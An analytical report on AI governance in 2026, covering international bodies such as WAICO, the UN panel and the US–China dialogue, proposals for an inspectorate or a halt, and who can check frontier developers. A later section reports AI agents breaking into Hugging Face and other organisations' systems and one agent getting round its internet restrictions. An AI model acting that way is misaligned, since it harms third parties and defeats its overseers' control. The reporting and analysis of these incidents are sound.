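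Kal Raustiala and David Victor studied this case in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). They called the arrangement a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue, with no ranking among them. Negotiators in a regime complex inherit rules from related agreements, and they take proposals to whichever forum favours them. Where two agreements conflict, diplomats often use vague wording, so countries settle much of the meaning later, when they apply the rules at home.

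A regime complex isn't necessarily polycentric, because its institutions may ignore one another.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. They defined centralisation as the extent to which a single global institution handles the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. Of the six considerations they weighed, political power and efficient participation favour a central body, while slowness and the difficulty of combining many members with strict rules count against one. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either approach, depending on the design.

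### Power and the cost of taking part

A central institution can influence governments and other organisations that scattered bodies could not. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Environmental treaties have no comparable centre, and when two of them overlap, neither has to defer to the UN Environment Programme. That is partly why the ozone treaty could encourage the use of HFCs for years while climate negotiators were trying to cut greenhouse gases.

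The WTO example also shows that a strong central institution can have drawbacks. The ozone treaty, which predates the WTO, used trade restrictions to bring countries in, and later environmental treaties might have benefited from doing the same. The WTO's power also depended on American support. The United States has blocked the appointment of new appeals judges, so the WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, and a government that loses a case can stall it by appealing. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that strong economic institutions may simply have reflected the power of the states behind them.

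One institution is also cheaper to run and to attend than many. Hundreds of environmental agreements have their own meetings and reporting requirements, and small governments struggle to keep up. Separate AI bodies compete for the same scarce machine-learning experts.

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined which countries belonged to seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The members of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none.

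The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new body led by China, has 38 founding members, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. At least three of them, China, Russia and Indonesia, had already endorsed the G20's AI principles, one of the seven initiatives in the UN count. WAICO therefore includes at most 35 of the 118 countries outside those initiatives, which leaves at least 83 outside all eight. All UN members may attend the UN's new yearly dialogue on AI, but attending gives a country much less influence than helping to draft the rules.

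### Slow to build and hard to change

In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. The number of pairs of parties that might need to negotiate with each other had risen from 171 to 7,750. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the Uruguay Round also covered services, farming and intellectual property, and created the WTO.

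Cihon and colleagues write that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, though the second period was actually a little over seven years, from December 1997 to February 2005. Much of the delay came from a condition, meant to make the treaty worthwhile, that the industrialised countries ratifying it account for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty couldn't take effect until Russia joined. If an AI treaty on this timetable took effect today, negotiations would have started around 2016, years before the release of ChatGPT.

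AI negotiations might be especially slow because a few states hold most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do. Cihon and colleagues also worry that those who already have the technology would set the rules in practice while everyone else was still negotiating.

A central institution may be brittle because the features that keep it stable also stop it from adapting. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. Critics accused the World Health Organization of giving companies undue influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. If a flagship AI agency failed publicly, governments might hesitate to try again. If an ineffective agency survived, it could make it harder to create a better one.

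A regime complex fails completely only if all its institutions fail at once, though a policy change by one major government could damage several that depend on its money. Designers can make a central body less brittle by giving its rules expiry dates or scheduling renegotiations. The ozone treaty did something similar by letting a two-thirds majority tighten its limits. Slowness is therefore a better argument against centralisation than brittleness, which depends mostly on design.

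### Many members or strict rules

Countries sign vague agreements more readily than demanding ones. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change wanted the United States to join but expected its Senate to reject binding commitments. They therefore let each country choose its own target but required reviews, so the president could join without Senate approval. The United States has since left twice, and the weaker terms still apply to the other members.

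Suppose a strict AI treaty prevents 80% of dangerous projects in the countries that join, but those countries host only 30% of such projects, so it prevents 24% of the total. A vague treaty that prevents 20% of projects in countries hosting 95% of them does slightly worse, at 19%. But if half the projects that the strict treaty would stop move to countries outside it, it prevents only 12%, and the vague treaty does better.

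Cihon and colleagues count this choice as a disadvantage of centralisation because a central body has to make it for all its members at once. Separate agreements let a powerful country accept some commitments and refuse others. Cihon and colleagues mention proposals to divide military AI into several treaties, covering matters such as testing standards, liability and limits on use. Some scholars think a US-led partnership in Asia and the Pacific helped climate policy in this way by obtaining voluntary promises from countries that the Kyoto Protocol didn't bind.

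The most capable AI models come from companies in very few countries, so an agreement between the United States and China alone could have considerable depth. Other countries would face the same risks but have no vote.

### Choosing a favourable forum

Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to give the result one wants. When developing countries tried to deal with intellectual property through the UN's trade and development conference, richer countries pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to what became the WTO. There they obtained rules that members could enforce with trade penalties. The United States has led most of the successful moves of this kind.

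Governments have done the same with AI. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019. Negotiations then moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and led to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which a small group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020.

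Weaker participants can use this tactic too. Campaigners who wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines grew tired of slow, consensus-based talks under a UN weapons convention. They backed a separate process in Ottawa, which produced a treaty in little more than a year. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and five European countries near Russia have since left. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. They would probably get a treaty faster, but without the countries most likely to build the weapons.

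### Whether separate bodies can coordinate

A central institution makes it easier to keep policies consistent, but separate institutions sometimes achieve this on their own. The 1947 tariff agreement and many later trade deals came together in the WTO in 1995, though this took nearly half a century and included long periods of inaction and forum shopping. On AI, European Union law closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, although the OECD has no authority over the EU.

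Cihon and colleagues conclude that a powerful and adaptable body with a manageable mandate would be beneficial, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether the existing bodies organise themselves before deciding whether to centralise further. This is sensible because governments can easily add another small forum but would find it hard to abolish a large organisation whose members benefit from it. But waiting is risky if a dangerous capability arrives before this period of observation ends. Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2020, when few governments thought they might have only a few years to prepare.

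### The international bodies in December 2026

| Body | Members | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assesses evidence in a yearly report | Doesn't prescribe policies |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies and civil society | Discusses policy at yearly meetings | Can't bind anyone |
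| OECD, including GPAI | Mostly wealthy democracies | Writes principles and definitions, and compares national policies | Its AI principles aren't legally binding |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States inside or outside Europe that ratify it | Commits them to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Exempts national security |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Launched by nine countries and the EU | Develops and compares ways of testing models | Has no legal right to inspect a company |
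| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Exchanges views on risks, with a planned channel for incidents | Its details are unsettled |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Promotes cooperation and access to AI | Its machinery is still new |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025, with the first two dialogues planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can give small countries evidence they couldn't gather themselves. But the most important evidence about frontier models belongs to a few companies, and the panel can't force them to share it.

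The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by the Council's own members. States may either apply its duties directly to private companies or address the risks by other means, so its effect depends heavily on national law.

The network of safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. Its members have tested models together to see whether their methods give similar results. But if they all adopt one method, they will all share its errors.

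### China's new organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Nine more countries have signed since, and China was the first to ratify.

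Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November. A Russian decree accepting the agreement took effect the same day, so the date may apply only to Russia. WAICO has already held its first summit, in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

To see where WAICO fits, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen international AI instruments and institutions. They rated how much each one emphasises seven families of principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the ratings into an index:

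orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

They also scored each one out of five for formalisation, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows seven of the fifteen.

| Institution or instrument | Who may join | Orientation | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
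| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| OECD principles | States with certain capabilities | −1.0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues found that Western-led bodies tend to choose members by shared values and focus on rights and safety. WAICO was open to any state, set no test of values and focused on development. They argued that no established multilateral body had all three features, so WAICO could be the basis for a second pole in AI governance.

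Their draft dates from June 2026, before the signing, so it describes China's plans for WAICO and not the organisation's conduct. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so independent checks of the coding are more valuable, though the affiliation doesn't make the coding wrong. The researchers had not yet tested whether separate coders would give the same scores.

The index also leans positive, because three principles add to the score and only two subtract from it. An institution that fully emphasised all five would score +1, which is UNESCO's score. UNESCO is also open to every state and gives development high priority. WAICO's position therefore looks unique partly because Guey and colleagues draw the line between UNESCO's +1.0 and WAICO's +2.0. The difference in emphasis is real, but smaller than the picture of two poles suggests.

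They made three testable predictions: members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, WAICO would impose no test of values, and its membership would overlap little with GPAI's. The early signs mostly fit. No G7 or EU country had joined by October, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, and those countries make up much of GPAI. Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions the purposes of the UN Charter but no political condition for joining. Russia fits the first prediction only partly, because it is outside most Western-led bodies but is not a typical developing country.

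The Business Times article also argues that WAICO can shape how people use AI without having authority. This is plausible, because a country whose officials train in Shanghai and whose hospitals run on Chinese models will find Chinese technical standards convenient to adopt, even if no treaty requires them. The strength of this influence depends on how much technology and money China actually provides.

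### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks. After a summit in Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which closely match except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but researchers usually reserve it for systems that far surpass people at nearly every intellectual task.

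A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers by mistake, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and an official in Washington would need a trusted way to explain. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what counts as an incident and who will answer at each end. If only attacks on critical infrastructure count, officials may not learn of a stolen model until somebody uses it.

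The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said AI must always remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

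In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more decisions but is harder to interpret. A commander who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software is "involved", but she may be unable to check the target.

Officials planned the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said earlier that month that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met. Rivals can cooperate on accidents while competing over chips, much as the United States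 and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and continued the arms race.

### Conflict, coordination and gaps

Cihon and colleagues proposed three questions for judging a regime complex over time: whether its institutions contradict one another, whether they take steps to work together, and whether they fill gaps in coverage. They suggested answering these by surveying experts, mapping the links between institutions, and using software to compare official texts. Readers can form a rough view of 2026 without such a study.

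The institutions' rules rarely contradict each other directly, mainly because few are binding. A country can follow the OECD's principles and belong to WAICO without breaking either's rules. Access to the technology causes sharper conflict. At the WAICO summit, an Iranian official called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models. The United States restricts exports and promotes Pax Silica, an initiative to protect AI and chip supply chains from China. China's ambassador in Washington has nevertheless invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

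AI institutions do coordinate to some extent. GPAI joined forces with the OECD in 2024, which removed one duplicate. WAICO's agreement treats the UN as the central forum, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. But Guey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg that mapped more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe, and only a weak division of labour. A hundred bodies that mostly do similar work can provide useful redundancy, but they also multiply the burden on countries with few diplomats.

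The record on gaps is worse. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues named two problems that no international law clearly covered: cyber warfare that uses AI, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The US–China incident channel might eventually help with the first. On military AI more broadly, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement in November supporting multilateral rules and a UN role, according to Elbalad News' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The statement only supports future rules, and the Netherlands isn't a leading developer of AI.

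The existing institutions mostly share the first of the five powers that a body can hold over a technology, setting rules, and many of their rules are voluntary. None can inspect a frontier developer without permission or order it to stop. The main proposals for reform differ on whether to create such a power and who should hold it.

### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they used their models. Companies would still own the technology, so this would be less centralised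 than the American advisers' 1946 proposal for a single body to own all uranium.

The agency would need something to measure. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, which cannot be copied. AI inspectors could count specialised chips, which only a few companies make, but they would also have to find out what the chips had computed. A trained model is a set of files that somebody could copy to another country in a few hours. The agency could do much less after a leak, so it would have to focus on training and on the security of the files.

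The main objection to the proposal is that it would need the consent of the United States and China, where most of the inspections would take place. Iran has shown how little IAEA inspectors can do without a government's permission, and the United States and China both hold vetoes in the Security Council. Banning dangerous uses while keeping peaceful ones is also harder with AI than with nuclear energy, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help both a bank and an attacker.

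Setting up an AI institution modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might not be quick either. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957, but most countries accepted inspections of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

Some people propose a joint international laboratory instead, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European centre for particle physics. If it replaced national projects, it would hold the technology itself and remove much of the reason to race. But each rival would have to trust the others to close their own projects, and the same problem defeated the 1946 plan.

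### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, goes much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The team drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable general AI until it could proceed safely. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

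The draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used roughly 20 times as many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Owners of more than 16 advanced chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in facilities that the coalition could monitor.

A rough calculation shows why the limit on chips is so low. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. With N chips, reaching the ban's threshold takes

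10²⁴ / (N × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

Sixteen chips would need about five years, so a small hidden cluster isn't much of a threat. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need about seven hours, so monitors would have to watch it almost continuously.

The threshold wouldn't stay safe forever, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the requirement halved every year, after ten years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 10²⁷ now. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Enforcing this ban is much more intrusive than counting chips, because a promising idea can fit in a notebook, and inspectors looking for it would have to question scientists and protect whistleblowers.

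MIRI's team believes the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concedes that the political will doesn't exist. Trump's speech in Shenzhen supports that assessment. Even with enough support, somebody would have to decide when development was safe enough to resume. A coalition led by two governments could delay that decision to protect its own power, or end the halt early because one government expected to win the race. A halt would also postpone benefits such as new medicines. Whether a halt is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

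### A network of networks

Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff defend the opposite approach in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025). They consider it premature to consolidate AI governance and propose a distributed "network of networks" that links governments, companies, researchers and civil society. They argue that no single body could know enough about such a fast-moving technology or respond to it quickly enough. If one forum stalled, others could continue, much as internet data can take another route around a broken connection.

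A network of institutions lets the existing bodies do what they do best. The safety institutes can compare test methods while the OECD collects national policies and the UN panel reviews the evidence. If the institutes found a better test, governments could adopt it without amending a treaty. The network also doesn't need the United States and China to accept a common authority first, so parts of it already work.

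It needs members who have enough money and expertise to contribute and who will share bad news. A government may hesitate to tell others about a weakness in a model that its own military uses. Kerry and colleagues' comparison with the internet is less reassuring than it sounds because the incentives differ. Internet standards spread because nearly everyone gains by being able to communicate, but a company that delays a profitable model for safety tests loses money and helps competitors that don't wait.

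The main objection to a network is that its members can notice a danger without being able to stop it. If ten countries agree that a model is too dangerous to release and an eleventh lets its company release it anyway, the ten can only persuade the eleventh or impose penalties of their own. Adding more forums does not solve this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse.

The choice between these proposals depends partly on whether people could recover from the first serious failure. If an AI system caused a large but limited accident, a network could investigate it and share the lessons, and separate countries could try different remedies. If the first failure could be irreversible, somebody would need the power to prevent it, and the few states with the most chips would have to accept common limits in advance.

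Governments that are unsure which case they face could still start by keeping better records of advanced chips. Inspectors and a halt would both depend on these records, and a network could use them to see where large training runs were possible. The obstacle is that the records would also show a rival how much computing power a country has and where.

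## Who can start, stop and check frontier AI development

An American company doesn't need a government licence to train an AI model more capable than any before it. It needs chips, electricity, money and skilled staff, and whoever supplies these can slow it down. But its managers decide when to start or halt the training run and when to sell the result. Governments and private groups have written many rules for frontier AI, but most take effect only after the managers have made these decisions.

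### From the training run to the release

Suppose a company in San Francisco spends months training a new model, first on huge amounts of text and then with reinforcement learning, which means rewarding it for finishing tasks such as repairing software. A chip maker or power company could in theory cut the project off during that time, but neither gains by losing a large, paying customer.

An AI developer's staff often start using a new model for their own work well before its release. A model that can break into computers is already dangerous at this stage, but outsiders mostly get access only if the developer invites them. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, though any of them could have refused.

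Before release, the company runs its own tests and asks outside teams to run others. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Trump ordered a scheme in June 2026 under which the government can examine frontier models before public release, but companies choose whether to take part.

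When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could also halt a release. The committee doesn't answer to the chief executive, though it is still part of OpenAI.

| Stage | Who can go ahead | Who can stop it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the data centre | The company and its investors | Suppliers, power companies and planning authorities | Suppliers and local officials |
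| Training | The company | Its managers or board | Its staff, and a few invited evaluators |
| Use inside the company | The company | Its managers or board | Its staff, and a few invited evaluators |
| Tests before release | The company, with evaluators it has chosen | Its managers or board | Evaluators, within agreed limits |
| Release | The company | Its managers or board | The public, mainly through the company's own report |
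| Use by customers | Anyone who accepts the terms | The company, the courts and, in Europe, the Commission | Users, victims and researchers |

### Promises that a company can rewrite

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until its safeguards reliably block requests for such help. Such a framework can stop a release, but the company itself defines the dangerous capability, runs the test and judges the result.

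A company can also change its promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since a careful company that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. But a promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, and the new policy doesn't require a pause in that case.

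Outside evaluators can expose weak reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR objected to its sample size and how its questions were framed. The criticism may have embarrassed Anthropic, but METR had no power to delay anything.

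Giving evaluators that power would not be enough, because their tests are still unreliable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, who finds it very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test settings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also found that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

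### What European and American law can do

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the company withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

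These powers have gaps. The Act doesn't require a company to get permission before releasing a model, so the Commission might not act until the model already has millions of users. Withdrawing a model doesn't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. The Act also mostly excludes models that a company uses only internally. A code of practice fills in some details for companies that sign it, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means.

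California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. California can therefore penalize a company for violating its framework, but not for writing a weak one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than an hour's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion.

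Illinois has gone beyond voluntary evaluation with SB 315, which requires outside audits. An audit is useful only if the auditor is competent and doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Two California bills introduced in 2025 address these concerns. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, through which people could report misconduct.

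The legal defence that SB 813 offers as a reward could backfire. If developers can get it from several private bodies, they will be tempted to choose the most lenient, much as makers of medical devices can choose among European certifiers.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to test the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump described it as morally binding. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own, according to Business Standard's *US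 AI accord*.

| Check | Can it block? | Can it penalise? | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | Yes, if the company applies it | Only inside the company | What the company publishes |
| Outside evaluators | No | No | Their findings, within the agreed limits |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on the EU market | Yes, up to 3% of turnover | The Commission can demand documents and run tests |
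| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, up to $1 million per violation | The framework, with some incidents reported to the state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Only for breaking the duties it creates | The results of an audit |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | No | No, but it rewards certification | Whether a model has a certificate |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced | No | Not developers | Who the auditors are |
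| White House accord | No | No | What the company or its auditor releases |

Public promises may have some legal force even when the document that contains them isn't legally binding. American consumer law forbids companies from deceiving customers, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take action against a developer that advertises an audit and doesn't carry it out. The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies and can compel them to hand over documents.

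### Who found the breach and who ordered the pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Hugging Face also went to law enforcement, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes. METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, published its findings on 26 August and has since begun looking into incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has also disclosed a testing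 incident.

The companies ordered the pauses that followed. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. After another agent got round limits on its internet access in September, OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI would also judge when it was safe to resume, which it said it would do once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

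Outsiders had little power to compel action. Police can investigate a computer crime and Hugging Face could sue for damage, but neither route gives anyone a quick way to halt training. It is also doubtful that California's reporting duty covered the breach, because the law counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Commission's enforcement powers began about three weeks after the attack, and they cover models on the European market rather than private experiments.

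The state attorneys general probably had the best claim to intervene. Not For Private Gain argues that many of the decisions OpenAI's staff made about testing and supervision fell within the commitments the company gave in 2025. That gives the attorneys general grounds to demand an explanation from the nonprofit's board. Oddly, though, the public has this influence only because of how OpenAI happened to organise itself, and would not have it over a rival with an ordinary corporate structure.

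### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers were improving AI faster than they could make it safe. He wanted every frontier company to host outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

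An evaluator working on a company's premises can ask why a worrying result never reached the final report, which someone testing a finished product can't do. The evaluator's freedom to publish matters just as much. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without the company's editorial control, but as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publications, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

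Anthropic went furthest. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees would have company laptops, office space and access comparable to its own risk assessors', as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe any removals in general terms and say whether it agrees with them. Other evaluators get less, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need its permission to publish.

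Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks this comparison works against the company. Large banks get teams of examiners, and he doubts that six people can keep up with the reports a frontier developer produces while also running their own tests. A bank examiner also represents an authority that can punish the bank, whereas if METR published a damning report, Anthropic could end the arrangement.

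OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The terms are narrower, as the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
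- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own safety tests, and can't share results about internal models with the public.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

thezvi welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked for much less than Altman had promised.

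OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, employees who see colleagues dismissed in such circumstances may tell evaluators less, and evaluators who work inside a company depend heavily on candid conversations.

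Money and personal ties raise further doubts. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued against this sort of commercial relationship. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* discloses that companies give it access and free use of their models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The connection is worth disclosing, but METR's blunt review in May is some evidence that it can criticise the company.

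Another weakness, which gets less attention, is that both companies rely on the same evaluator. METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and it investigates incidents and tests models at both companies. If it overlooks a type of risk, the public loses protection against that risk at both. Each additional evaluator also gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

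On 3 December the signatories of the accord met White House officials and agreed on a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they will hire an external auditor by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. A company that misses these dates faces no stated penalty.

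### Who should set the pace

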